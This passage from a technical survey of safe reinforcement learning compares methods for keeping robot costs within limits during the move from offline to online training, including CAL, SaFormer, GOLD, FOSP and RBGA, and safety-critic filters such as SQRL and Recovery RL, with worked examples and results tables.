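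The errors also tend to be underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates. Suppose three actions all have a true cost of 20, and the critic's estimates are 15, 20 and 25. The errors average zero, but a policy that minimises predicted cost picks the action with the estimate of 15. The critic's targets then spread that underestimate to earlier states. Wu and colleagues confirmed this for SAC-Lag by comparing its estimates with average costs over 100 test episodes. In the two tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated cost and the policy often broke the limit.

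Measuring cost directly solves only part of the problem. If the critic underestimates every cost by half, the measured costs will still exceed the limit, and $\lambda$ can rise to twice the value it would need with an accurate critic, which cancels the error. But the robot keeps violating its limit until then. If the critic ranks actions wrongly, a larger $\lambda$ may even push the policy toward the more dangerous ones.

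Wu and colleagues' remedy, CAL, trains several cost critics from different random starting points and estimates cost as their mean plus $k$ times their standard deviation. If four critics predict 14, 18, 18 and 22, the mean is 18 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. With $k=0.5$ the estimate is 19.4, just inside a limit of 20, and with $k=2$ it is 23.7, which is over the limit. Unlike CPQ's penalty, this added margin shrinks as the critics train on more data and their predictions converge.

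CAL also changes the weight that the policy uses, from $\lambda$ to

$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big(0,\;\lambda-b\,(d-\hat C)\big),$$

where $\hat C$ is the cautious estimate and $b$ is a fixed positive number. The weight rises at once when $\hat C$ is above the limit and falls when it is below, much as with the proportional term in PID control. Stooke and colleagues had noted a similar damping effect in the older penalty method from which this formula comes.

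In the experiments, setting $k=0$ increased violations, and in two button-pressing tasks the final policy exceeded the limit. Setting $b=0$ made cost and reward oscillate severely, while a very large $b$ slowed learning. When data were limited, the full method clearly outperformed SAC-Lag with PID control on every benchmark task. It also matched the best on-policy methods in reward and safety with far fewer samples and violations. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's episodes.

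These agents learned from scratch, so the results don't show how CAL would handle critics already trained on logged data. In PointButton2, where costs are sparse, the supposedly cautious estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. This is discouraging for the move from offline to online learning, because critics trained on data with few costs can all make similar predictions that are too low.

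Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform. The policy placed bids for advertisers, each with a target return on investment, and the platform could update it only once a week. The test produced 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks. The five methods differed little in the first week, when all had violation rates between 30% and 33%. By the fourth week, the rate was 17% for CAL and 23% for SAC-Lag with PID control.

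### Choosing the weight offline

Chemingui and colleagues choose the weight before the agent acts, with the method described earlier that picks from a few fixed values. For each candidate $\lambda$, they combine reward and cost into one signal,

$$r'=r-\lambda\,\big(c-(1-\gamma)\,d\big),$$

and pass it to an ordinary offline algorithm. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=5$, a step with a cost of 1 loses $0.95\lambda$ and a clean step gains $0.05\lambda$.

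The main experiments use five values of the weight $\lambda$, from 0 to 5. EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among uncertain options, keeps a probability for each value. Every ten training steps it draws a value, and it lowers that value's probability more if the policy scores well under $r'$. This update carries out the minimum over $\lambda$ in the Lagrangian. When the policy's cost is too high, large weights give low scores, so they keep more of their probability and training uses them more often. The method needs no separate estimate of the policy's cost, whereas the earlier algorithm by Le and colleagues needs four policy evaluations in every round.

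With a limit of 5, average cost was within the limit on all eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks. In DroneCircle, with a limit of 40, none of the five fixed weights ended with a cost near the limit. Moving from the third-largest weight to the second-largest cut the cost from about 75 to 3 and the normalised reward from 0.82 to 0.52. Switching between weights during training did better, with a cost of 34 and a reward of 0.65.

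The range still has to be wide enough. When Chemingui and colleagues capped $\lambda$ at 2 instead of 5, the average cost in DroneCircle rose from about a quarter of the limit to 13 times the limit. They could measure this increase because they tested the policies in a simulator.

This approach avoids a runaway value like BEAR-Lag's 1,500, but it doesn't give SAC-Lag a starting multiplier, because training ends with probabilities over several weights from a different algorithm with its own critics. Chemingui and colleagues list the move from offline to online learning as future work. Their method could supply a safer starting policy, but the engineer would still have to set $\lambda$.

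### Policies that take a cost target

Another option is to drop the multiplier and make the cost limit an input to the policy. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The transformer predicts the next action from recent states and actions, the reward still to earn, and the cost still allowed. As *CORMA* (2026) explains, the allowed cost starts at the limit, and the system subtracts each cost as it occurs. The user can change the limit without retraining.

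The target works because the network has learned which actions appeared in logged episodes with a similar remaining cost. If no logged episode had a cost as low as the target, the network has to extrapolate. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an extra check and a procedure for online fine-tuning.

SaFormer proposes many actions, each with its own reward target, and a second transformer predicts the total future cost of each action. The system discards actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, then takes the one with the highest reward target from the rest. Without this check, SaFormer broke more than half of the limits that Zhang and colleagues tested.

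SaFormer uses fine-tuning when the cost limit is stricter than those the logs cover. It sets a target cost somewhat below the limit, runs an episode, and labels the episode with the cost it actually incurred. It then adds the episode to the data and trains again. An episode that misses the target is still useful because its label is correct and its cost may be lower than any in the logs.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the HalfCheetah robot, with joint torque as the cost. They removed every logged episode with a cost under 3,928 and set limits as low as 3,700. At the 3,700 limit, the average cost fell from 4,046 before fine-tuning to 3,656 after 200 new episodes, and SaFormer also met the other eight limits.

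Two hundred episodes is a small number, but the first of them probably exceeded the limit, since the starting policy's average cost was 9% above it. Zhang and colleagues give the average cost before and after fine-tuning, which doesn't show how many of the episodes exceeded the limit. Torque is also an easier cost to learn from than rare collisions, so 200 episodes might not be enough for other tasks.

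Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Constrained Decision Transformer on live experience. The table compares it with Marvel at the end of training, with a cost limit of 20.

| Task | Transformer offline, reward / cost | Transformer fine-tuned | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 521.7 / 18.3 | 468.7 / 9.3 | 603.9 / 19.8 |
| BallRun | 448.5 / 48.5 | 449.0 / 50.3 | 306.6 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 328.7 / 18.1 | 320.2 / 23.1 | 341.3 / 19.5 |
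| CarRun | 553.9 / 25.1 | 542.0 / 23.3 | 547.5 / 18.2 |
| AntCircle | 221.6 / 54.7 | 161.2 / 36.4 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 1358.0 / 24.3 | 1536.7 / 3.9 | 1544.8 / 20.0 |

The transformer met the cost limit in two of the six tasks before fine-tuning and in two after. It improved on HalfCheetah, ending with nearly the same reward as Marvel at a fifth of the cost. On CarCircle, its cost rose from just within the limit to above it, and on BallRun, its cost stayed at more than twice the limit. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to a fine-tuning process not designed for this model. Aiming below the limit, as SaFormer does, might have helped, but this comparison did not include it.

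## Letting the offline policy guide a new one

Fine-tuning changes the offline policy itself, and bad updates can destroy what it learned from the logs. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) show this on a problem without a cost limit. They trained a policy to medium performance, then continued training it with an untrained critic. The critic's poor estimates soon ruined the policy.

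An alternative is to freeze the offline policy and use it as a guide while a second policy learns from live episodes. The guide can't get worse, because nothing updates it. But the new policy often starts with no skill, so the safety of the first episodes depends on how much control the new policy gets and when.

### Jump-start learning

In jump-start learning, the guide chooses the first $h$ actions of each episode and the new policy chooses the rest. At first $h$ covers nearly the whole episode. Each time the two policies' combined performance reaches a set threshold, the algorithm lowers $h$, until the new policy acts alone. If the guide controls the ball for 240 of its 250 steps, the new policy only has to learn the last ten, starting from states that a competent policy reached. A variant draws $h$ at random for every episode.

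The main benefit is easier exploration. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and only one sequence earns a reward. Random exploration finds it about once in a million episodes. Uchendu and colleagues prove that with a guide, the experience needed grows only polynomially with the length of the task. Their proof assumes that the guide visits the states that the best policy visits, even if it chooses the wrong actions there. This assumption may fail under a cost limit. A cautious guide might keep the ball in the middle of the circle, while the best policy drives fast near the edge. The guide's costs would be low, but the new policy would get no practice near the edge, where it needs it.

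Neither the algorithm nor the proof includes a cost, but a late handover still limits the harm. If the guide's expected cost is at most 11 and no step costs more than 1, the new policy can control the last nine steps of every episode and the expected cost will stay within 20, whatever the new policy does. An earlier handover needs some evidence that the new policy is safe, which a threshold on reward does not provide.

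### Choosing between two policies at every step

Policy expansion, or PEX, mixes the policies more finely. Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, have the frozen policy and the new one each propose an action at every step. The agent then takes proposal $a_i$ with probability

$$P(a_i)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a_i)/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(Q(s,a_j)/\alpha)} .$$

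This formula is a softmax, and the temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly it favours the higher value. If the critic assigns 10 to the gentle push and 12 to the hard push, the formula selects the hard push 88% of the time at a temperature of 1. The critic comes from offline training and keeps learning from both logged and live data. Of the two policies, only the new one changes.

Zhang and colleagues designed PEX for reward alone, so it favors a dangerous push if the expected reward is higher. Later versions subtract a weighted cost from the value. The choice then depends on estimating the cost of an action that may not be in the logs, and estimates are least accurate for such actions.

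### Guided Online Distillation

*Guided Online Distillation* (GOLD; Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies jump-start learning to tasks with safety constraints. It starts from logs of expert behaviour, such as recordings of human drivers. Large transformers imitate this behaviour well but are slow to run, and the logs contain few collisions to learn from. GOLD therefore uses a transformer only as the guide and trains a small, fast network to replace it.

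The guide is a decision transformer, which works like the Constrained Decision Transformer described earlier but receives no cost budget. Its input covers the last 20 steps. The new policy is an ordinary network with two layers of 256 units. It takes 0.03 seconds to make 100 decisions, compared with 0.31 seconds for the transformer.

During live learning the replay buffer contains actions by both policies, which causes trouble for an ordinary critic because it tries to evaluate the current policy from another policy's data. GOLD uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never asks the critic about an action that isn't in the data. It trains a second network, $V(s)$, to minimise

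$$\big|\tau-\mathbf 1[\,Q(s,a)<V(s)\,]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2$$

over the recorded actions, and uses $r+\gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q$. With $\tau=0.9$, an error counts nine times as much when $V$ is too low as when it is too high. If a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 0 and 10, $V$ settles at 9. It therefore approximates the value of the best recorded action, whichever policy took it. The new policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones.

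This suits mixed data, but during the transition the critic probably underestimates the cost of a new policy's early actions. The critic's estimates are based on the agent continuing about as well as the best recorded actions, and a new policy will do worse.

GOLD handles cost by subtracting it from the reward at a fixed rate:

$$r'=r-\lambda c .$$

Li and colleagues include a cost limit in their formal problem, but their training procedure never uses it. GOLD may produce a policy with low cost, but it doesn't enforce the limit, because nothing raises $\lambda$ when cost is too high. A user who wanted a cost of 10 instead of 20 would have to try different weights, which is the difficulty Ray and colleagues raised with fixed penalties.

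The final policies performed well. The table compares their average reward and cost with those of IQL from scratch on five of the eight control tasks.

| Task | Transformer guide, reward / cost | IQL from scratch | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 450.3 / 40.4 | 630.7 / 17.5 | 688.3 / 3.2 |
| Car-Goal | 16.4 / 49.9 | 22.8 / 20.4 | 30.5 / 10.8 |
| Car-Button | 26.5 / 20.8 | 28.9 / 12.5 | 42.0 / 6.5 |
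| Point-Goal | 24.1 / 15.2 | 31.6 / 10.5 | 33.9 / 8.3 |
| Point-Push | 4.6 / 45.4 | 5.3 / 34.1 | 8.0 / 20.4 |

In all eight tasks, GOLD earned more reward at lower cost than either its guide or IQL alone. CVPO, an algorithm with an explicit constraint, was more competitive. Trained from scratch, it reached a cost of 7.4 in Car-Circle and a slightly lower cost than GOLD in Point-Push, but it earned less reward than GOLD in every task.

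Li and colleagues also tested driving in the MetaDrive simulator, with traffic replayed from Waymo's recordings of real roads. They used 10,000 scenes for training and 1,000 for testing. GOLD reached the destination in 73% of test scenes, compared with 54% for the guide, 58% for CVPO from scratch and 40% for IQL from scratch. Average cost hardly differed, at 1.15 for GOLD, 1.25 for the guide and 1.05 for CVPO, with standard deviations of about 2, so the results don't show that GOLD drives more safely.

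The guide controls most of each early episode, so its own cost matters during the transition. The first live episodes in Car-Circle probably had a cost of around 40, twice the limit that Chen and colleagues set for their circle tasks. The cost fell to its final value of 3.2 only as training continued.

### FOSP: imagined practice and a softmax with cost

Cao and colleagues built FOSP for robots that use camera images. It combines policy expansion with a world model, a network that takes an image and an action and predicts the next internal state, reward and cost. The agent trains on 15-step sequences generated by the world model, so it needs less live interaction.

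FOSP also estimates the probability that the policy will reach an unsafe state from its current one. Training pulls this reachability estimate $u(s)$ towards

$$\max\big(\mathbf 1[\,s\text{ is unsafe}\,],\;\gamma_u\,u(s')\big).$$

With the published $\gamma_u=0.99$, a state ten steps before a certain violation has an estimate of 0.90, and one 100 steps before it has 0.37. The estimate then decides what the policy should care about. Leaving out constants and a further penalty term, the policy maximises

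$$(1-u)\,A_r(s,a)-u\,A_c(s,a),$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the extra reward and extra cost of an action compared with the policy's average. Where a violation is unlikely, the robot pursues reward. Where one is almost certain, it tries to keep cost down. The goal is zero cost, so FOSP has no budget of 20 to spend.

When live learning begins, Cao and colleagues freeze the offline policy, add a new one and choose between them with PEX's softmax. Instead of reward alone, the softmax uses the score

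$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\frac{Q(s,a)}{Q_{\max}}-\frac{Q_c(s,a)}{C_{\max}},$$

which divides each prediction by the largest discounted total possible. Suppose the hard push has a normalised reward of 0.6 and a normalised cost of 0.5, for a score of 0.1. The gentle push has 0.4 and 0, for a score of 0.4. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot chooses the gentle push 95% of the time.

The published temperature is 10, however, which gives the gentle push a probability of only 50.7%. If rewards are never negative, two scores can differ by at most 2, so even the best possible action would get only 55% against the worst. The paper's softmax is therefore close to a coin toss. The pseudocode also seems to choose a policy once per episode, although the text describes a choice in every state. If the choice is made once per episode, the new policy would run about half of the first live episodes by itself.

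Either the code scales the values differently, or something other than the softmax keeps FOSP safe. The second explanation is plausible, because the new policy also gets the offline critics and can train in the world model. But when Cao and colleagues fine-tuned without policy expansion, the change from offline to online was less stable, so having two policies apparently helps.

The FOSP experiments used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images as input. The table gives average episode costs before and after 500,000 steps of fine-tuning. SafeDreamer is a world-model method with a Lagrange multiplier, Recovery RL uses a separate policy to escape danger, and DreamerV3 ignores cost.

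| Task | FOSP | SafeDreamer | Recovery RL | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.4 → 0.2 | 1.5 → 0.02 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 82.3 → 85.1 |
| PointButton1 | 9.5 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 4.5 | 10.3 → 2.8 | 167.7 → 157.9 |
| PointPush1 | 18.1 → 0.1 | 17.8 → 0.12 | 24.8 → 0.5 | 30.9 → 26.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 7.5 → 0.23 | 8.6 → 0.3 | 53.2 → 0.3 | 367.1 → 290.2 |
| CarGoal2 | 1.6 → 0.07 | 0.7 → 0.09 | 0.6 → 0.13 | 231.0 → 287.9 |

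FOSP's final cost averaged 0.54, about half of SafeDreamer's 1.01. Nearly all the difference comes from PointButton1, and on the other four tasks the two were about equally safe. FOSP has a clearer advantage in reward, which ended higher than SafeDreamer's on every task. DreamerV3 earned even more reward, but its cost averaged 171.

FOSP's costs during fine-tuning are more informative here than its final ones. In PointGoal1, cost rose from 1.45 to 3.4 after 20,000 steps and was still 2.7 after 50,000, before falling to 0.33 at 100,000. The extra collisions in the first 20,000 steps brought no improvement in reward. On the other four tasks, cost was lower at 20,000 steps than at the start. In PointPush1, it fell from 18.1 to 1.2. All of these costs are low compared with benchmark limits of 20 or more per episode, but the starting policies were also within such limits.

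The logs had to include both safe and unsafe episodes. The standard set had 200 episodes each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. When the logs had only safe episodes, the world model learned to predict no safety violations, and the policy became reckless. With only unsafe episodes, the policy became too cautious to finish the task. Fine-tuning also failed when the camera images changed a lot, even though the task was the same.

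### RBGA: tracking what is left of the budget

A guide that was safe at the start of an episode may no longer be affordable after a collision. RBGA, the method by Yu and colleagues from October 2026, takes this into account. At step $t$ it computes the remaining budget

$$b_t=d-\sum_{j<t}\gamma^j c_j .$$

In the experiments $\gamma$ is 1 here, so the budget is simply the limit minus the cost so far.

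RBGA adapts jump-start learning's time limit on the guide. The maximum guide horizon starts at the full 75 steps of an episode and shrinks steadily to zero over the first 40,000 of 100,000 training updates. For each episode, the algorithm draws $h$ at random between zero and that maximum. The guide may act only before step $h$, and after that the new policy acts alone.

Before step $h$, both policies propose an action, and a cost estimator predicts the remaining cost of the episode for each. With $\gamma=1$ the rule is as follows:

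- The guide acts if its predicted cost fits the remaining budget and is at most $\zeta$ higher than the new policy's. In the experiments $\zeta$ is 1.
- If the guide fails either test and the new policy's predicted cost fits the budget, the new policy acts.
- If neither fits the budget, the action with the lower predicted cost wins.

Suppose the limit is 30 and the episode has accumulated a cost of 18, which leaves a budget of 12. The estimator predicts a further cost of 9.5 for the guide's action and 9 for the new policy's. The guide acts, because 9.5 is below both 12 and 10. If the prediction for the guide's action were 11, the new policy would act instead, even though both predictions are below 12. Now suppose a bad contact adds a cost of 5, which leaves a budget of 7, and the predictions are again 9.5 and 9. Neither action is predicted to keep the episode within its limit, so the new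 policy acts because its prediction is lower. The expected total is then 32.

The predictions are also biased against the guide. Each one gives the cost of taking a single action and then following the *new* policy for the rest of the episode, so it doesn't reflect whether the guide could finish safely by itself. Early in training, when the new policy performs poorly, both predictions will be high and the choice will depend on small differences between them.

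### What RBGA's bound allows

Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the expected cost of the combined policy $\pi$ in terms of the new policy $\pi_o$. If every cost prediction is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth and $H$ is the current maximum guide horizon, then

$$[J_c(\pi)-d]_+\;\le\;[J_c(\pi_o)-d]_+ +(\zeta+2\varepsilon)\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\frac{H-t}{H+1},$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ or zero, whichever is larger. The first term on the right is the new policy's own violation, and everything after it is an addition. With perfect predictions and $\zeta=0$, the theorem says only that the guide does not make the violation worse. It can't establish that the guide removes any of it.

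The additions are also large. With $\gamma=1$ and a horizon of 75, the sum is 37.5. With $\zeta=1$, the bound then allows 37.5 extra units of cost, more than the whole limit of 30, even if every prediction is exact. If the new policy alone would have a cost of 60, the bound permits up to 97.5. An error of 2 in the predictions would multiply the addition by five.

This version of the bound assumes the new policy stays fixed for the whole episode. In the experiments, each simulated robot takes eight steps between rounds of ten updates, so the policy changes about 90 times during an episode. A second theorem covers this case by adding a term for every update that raises the new policy's expected cost. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that accurate cost predictions do not control that term.

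### Who acts before the cost estimator works

RBGA's estimator starts untrained and learns only from live experience, so something else has to choose the first actions. Yu and colleagues describe two phases in their appendix. First, 512 simulated robots collect 500,000 steps, or about 6,700 full episodes, without any learning. Then training begins, with ten updates after every 4,096 steps. For the first 2,000 updates, the agent ignores the budget and uses only the random handover, in which the guide acts until step $h$ and the new policy acts afterwards. These updates take another 820,000 steps, or about 10,900 episodes.

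The budget rule therefore has no effect during roughly the first 17,600 episodes. The handover step is random between zero and 75 at the start, so the new policy controls about half of all steps in this period. The new policy's network is untrained for the first 6,700 episodes. The weight on cost also gives little protection. It starts at 0.001 and rises by about 0.001 at most once per round of data collection, so it can't be much above 0.2 when the period ends.

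These episodes are at least the beginning of the transition, and RBGA's distinguishing feature is switched off throughout them. This is harmless in a simulator. On a real hand, an engineer would want the guide to keep control until the estimator had learned something, or would train the estimator on the logs first. Training on the logs, however, brings back the problem of estimating costs for actions that the logs don't contain.

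### RBGA's experiments

The main tests use four simulated tasks with two robotic hands. In Finger and Joint, the hands pass a ball to a target position. In ArmFinger and ArmJoint, one hand throws an object and the other catches it. The safety rule limits how far the index finger may bend; it applies to one joint in the Joint tasks and to several in the Finger tasks. Yu and colleagues replaced the original 0-or-1 cost with a continuous one, which gives the critics more to learn from, and set the cost limit at 30 per episode. They trained the guide with IQL on a million logged steps per task and the new policy with SAC-Lag.

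Yu and colleagues report that RBGA kept cost close to the limit, though it may still have exceeded it, and achieved the highest reward and success rate on all four tasks. The comparisons included direct fine-tuning, learning from scratch, and versions of jump-start learning and PEX with a Lagrange multiplier added. The results come from three training runs per task.

Yu and colleagues ran two ablations. In the first, they switched off the budget rule but kept the shrinking guide horizon. Cost took longer to come within the limit, and reward was no better. The budget rule therefore shortens the period of violation, though the result implies that cost was still above the limit for a while with the rule on. The second ablation compared ways of phasing out the guide. Drawing the handover step at random, up to a slowly falling maximum, gave steady learning. Several versions of the original jump-start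 schedule, which lowers the handover step in stages, fluctuated widely or collapsed, probably because each stage suddenly puts the new policy in states it has not practised.

RBGA also worked with a different online algorithm, DDPG-Lag, although it temporarily lost reward on ArmJoint. On two further tasks, a mobile robot with an arm had to close a drawer or move an object without driving into a forbidden area. The cost ended within or close to the limit on both tasks, though on the drawer task it first had to come down from above the limit.

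In the real-robot test, an arm and a five-fingered hand grasped a cube using a policy trained entirely in simulation. This shows that the finished policy transfers to hardware, but the test did not assess safety during learning on a physical robot.

### Why guidance failed in Marvel's tests

Chen and colleagues compared Marvel with jump-start learning and PEX and got very different results. The table shows average costs a fifth of the way through training and at the end, where the cost limit is 20 throughout.

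| Task | Guide alone | Jump-start | PEX | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 11.0 | 137.5 → 165.4 | 119.7 → 39.9 | 88.9 → 10.9 |
| BallRun | 3.0 | 37.2 → 92.1 | 42.9 → 88.8 | 75.4 → 5.6 |
| CarCircle | 14.0 | 36.3 → 130.0 | 69.4 → 142.9 | 16.4 → 12.7 |
| CarRun | 72.0 | 140.8 → 128.2 | 112.5 → 38.8 | 74.3 → 7.2 |

Every guided run in the table ended above the limit, while learning from scratch ended within it on all four tasks. With jump-start guidance, the BallCircle robot finished with almost no reward and, if each step outside the zone has a cost of 1, spent more than 80% of its 200-step episodes outside. On AntCircle and HalfCheetah, which are not in the table, the guided runs stayed within the limit, but mostly by achieving very little. The exception was PEX on AntCircle, which earned the highest reward of any method on that task.

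The sharpest contrast is with GOLD, which also uses jump-start guidance and tests a simulated car on a circle task. Final costs without a guide were roughly similar in the two studies, at 7.4 and 17.5 for GOLD's two comparison algorithms and 12.7 in Marvel's tests. With a guide, the final cost was 3.2 for GOLD but 130.0 for the jump-start comparison in Marvel's tests.

The quality of the guide probably affects how good the final policy is, but it doesn't explain a cost of 130. GOLD's transformer learned from about 100,000 expert episodes, while Marvel's guides were ordinary CPQ policies trained on logs of mixed quality. Yet Marvel's CarCircle guide was much safer than GOLD's, with a cost of 14.0 against 40.4. Li and colleagues also tried a weaker guide that simply imitated the experts, and the final cost rose only to 13.6. In BallCircle, Chen and colleagues switched to a BEAR-Lag guide with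 more than twice the reward and a cost of 19, but jump-start costs were still 150.2 and 163.0.

The learning algorithm is a better candidate explanation. GOLD's IQL can use data from any mixture of policies. Marvel's comparisons used SAC-Lag, whose critics are trained to evaluate the new policy from a buffer partly filled by the guide. These comparisons also started with the critics from offline training, which is especially harmful for PEX because it also uses the critic to choose actions. In BallCircle, CPQ's reward critic tended to rank good actions below bad ones, so the softmax would have favoured the worse proposal.

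Two results complicate this explanation. GOLD's cost in Car-Circle rose only from 3.2 to 3.9 when CVPO replaced IQL, so a learner without IQL's tolerance for mixed data can still do well. Guidance also failed with BEAR's critics, although BEAR does not inflate the cost of unfamiliar actions as CPQ does. Inherited critics may harm a new policy even without CPQ's distortion, because they describe the behaviour of a different policy.

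The amount of training also differed. Marvel's BallCircle runs lasted 1,500 episodes, while RBGA, which also uses SAC-Lag but with new critics, trained for more than half a million. RBGA had already trained for over ten times as many episodes as Marvel when its budget rule took effect. Too little training would explain why jump-start costs rose between the checkpoints on three of the four tasks, as the new policy took over more of each episode before it was ready. It doesn't explain why learning from scratch did better with the same number of episodes.

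It is harder to judge whether poor tuning contributed to the failure. Chen and colleagues gave the guided methods the same adaptive multiplier control as Marvel, which they consider an improvement on the original designs. A multiplier that stayed too low could explain high costs early in training. But with the published gains and one adjustment per update, a BallCircle cost that stayed around 140 to 165 would have pushed the multiplier past 5 by the end of training, compared with a good starting value of 0.65 for Marvel. More weight on cost evidently didn't help, which again suggests that the critics couldn't tell safe actions from dangerous ones. The handover schedule may also have been at fault. Yu and colleagues also saw jump-start schedules collapse with SAC-Lag, so the failure isn't specific to one group's code.

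The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of critics inherited from one policy, a new policy that had to learn from them, and a handover that came too soon. Running GOLD's learner with Marvel's guide, logs and 1,500 episodes would test this directly. Until someone does, an engineer should not count on a safe guide to keep the new policy safe. The guide keeps cost low only on the steps it controls. Jump-start learning, GOLD and RBGA eventually hand all of those steps to the new policy, while PEX and FOSP keep the guide but let the new policy act from the start.

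## Blocking or replacing risky actions during fine-tuning

A safety filter works on every step, unlike a guide policy. The new policy proposes each action, and a critic trained beforehand estimates how likely that action is to end in failure. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the system draws another action from the same policy or substitutes one from a different policy.

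Most of these methods count failures instead of adding up costs. A failure is an event such as a fall or a breakage, and it usually ends the episode. Let $f(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The safety critic learns

$$Q_f(s,a)=f(s)+(1-f(s))\,\gamma_f\,\mathbb E\big[Q_f(s',a')\big].$$

This works like the cost critic's target, except that counting stops at the first failure. With $\gamma_f=1$, the value is the probability of ever failing. With a smaller $\gamma_f$, failures further in the future count less.

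### False alarms and misses

Suppose the ball-shaped robot's new policy proposes 10,000 actions, enough for 40 episodes. 100 of these actions would each send the ball out of the safe zone for an average of 20 steps, and the other 9,900 are harmless. Without a filter, the average episode cost is $100\times 20/40=50$. The table gives invented figures for a critic whose predictions are roughly right, assuming that every replacement action is harmless.

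| | No filter | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 0 | 70 | 95 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0 | 198 | 594 |
| Average episode cost | 50 | 15 | 2.5 |

Both thresholds bring the average cost under the limit of 20. If a single exit is unacceptable, neither is strict enough, because even at 0.05 the ball leaves the zone about once in eight episodes. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 blocks 25 more dangerous actions and 396 more harmless ones. At 0.05, 86% of the blocked actions would have been harmless.

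The threshold applies to single actions, so an engineer can't calculate the expected episode cost from it alone. That cost also depends on how often the policy proposes dangerous actions, which changes as the policy learns. If dangerous proposals became twice as common, a threshold of 0.2 would leave an average cost of 30.

### SQRL and Recovery RL

*Learning to be Safe* introduced a filter of this kind, called SQRL, in 2020. The agent first practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, and trains its safety critic there. It then fine-tunes on the real task with the critic frozen. At each step the filter draws several actions from the policy, discards those the critic rates above the risk threshold, and samples from the rest. If none passes, the agent takes the least risky one. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot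 and limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

The critic's prediction for an action depends on what the agent does next. Early practice data come from a nearly random policy, so even a safe action is often followed by an unsafe one. A critic trained on all of those data could reject safe actions too. SQRL therefore trains the critic on recent episodes that the agent ran with the filter on. During practice it also favours actions whose estimated risk is just under the threshold, because their outcomes best help the critic separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

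In simulation, a point robot passing two lava pits fell in only 1% of the time during fine-tuning. With a threshold of 0.05 it took the long way round, and with 0.2 it went straight between the pits. A four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then fine-tuned at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with plain SAC. A robotic hand turning a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but plain SAC turned the cube better. The thresholds have to be chosen in the practice phase, because testing different values on the real task would be unsafe.

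SQRL has a theorem that every policy stays within the risk threshold during fine-tuning. It assumes that the critic is exactly right and that practice covered every state and action that fine-tuning will reach. The coverage assumption is hard to accept because fine-tuning is supposed to go beyond earlier experience. The theorem also assumes that every safe state has some action leading to another safe state, which is false for a ball already moving too fast to stop before the line.

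A further assumption rules out small risks by requiring that each action either cannot cause a failure on the next step or does so with a probability above the threshold. Without this assumption, a filter with a perfect critic can pass every action even when failure is likely over many steps. Suppose $\gamma_f=0.9$ and each action has a 1% chance of causing a failure. The correct value of $Q_f$ is then about 0.08, so every action passes a threshold of 0.1, but the robot has a 92% chance of failing within 250 steps.

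Recovery RL, also from 2020, replaces a rejected action with one from a separate recovery policy whose only purpose is to get away from danger. This helps when the task policy proposes only hard pushes, because resampling would just produce more of them. *Failure-Aware RL* points out that the name is a little misleading, because the recovery policy acts before a failure and doesn't repair anything afterwards.

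### Conservative Safety Critics

A critic that overestimates risk should miss fewer dangerous actions. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train one by minimising the average of

$$\tfrac12\big(Q_f(s,a)-y\big)^2+\alpha\Big(Q_f(s,a)-\mathbb E_{\tilde a\sim\pi}\big[Q_f(s,\tilde a)\big]\Big)$$

over recorded states and actions, where $y$ is the usual target and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term with $\alpha$ raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for recorded actions. If the critic could set every estimate freely, the result would be

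$$Q_f(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\,|\,s)}{\beta(a\,|\,s)}-1\right),$$

where $\beta(a\,|\,s)$ is the share of action $a$ in the records for state $s$. Suppose hard pushes make up 1% of the recorded actions and 5% of the policy's. The penalty raises their estimated risk by $4\alpha$ and lowers that of gentle pushes by $0.04\alpha$. Like CPQ's penalty, it responds to unfamiliarity, but it disappears where the policy matches the data.

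In each state, the agent samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The method also sets a risk threshold, which becomes stricter when the previous batch of episodes had more failures. But as Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the practical version, the agent takes the least risky action even if it doesn't meet the threshold, so the threshold doesn't affect the choice.

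They prove a bound on each new policy's probability of failure. With high probability,

$$P_{\text{fail}}(\pi_{k+1})\le\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

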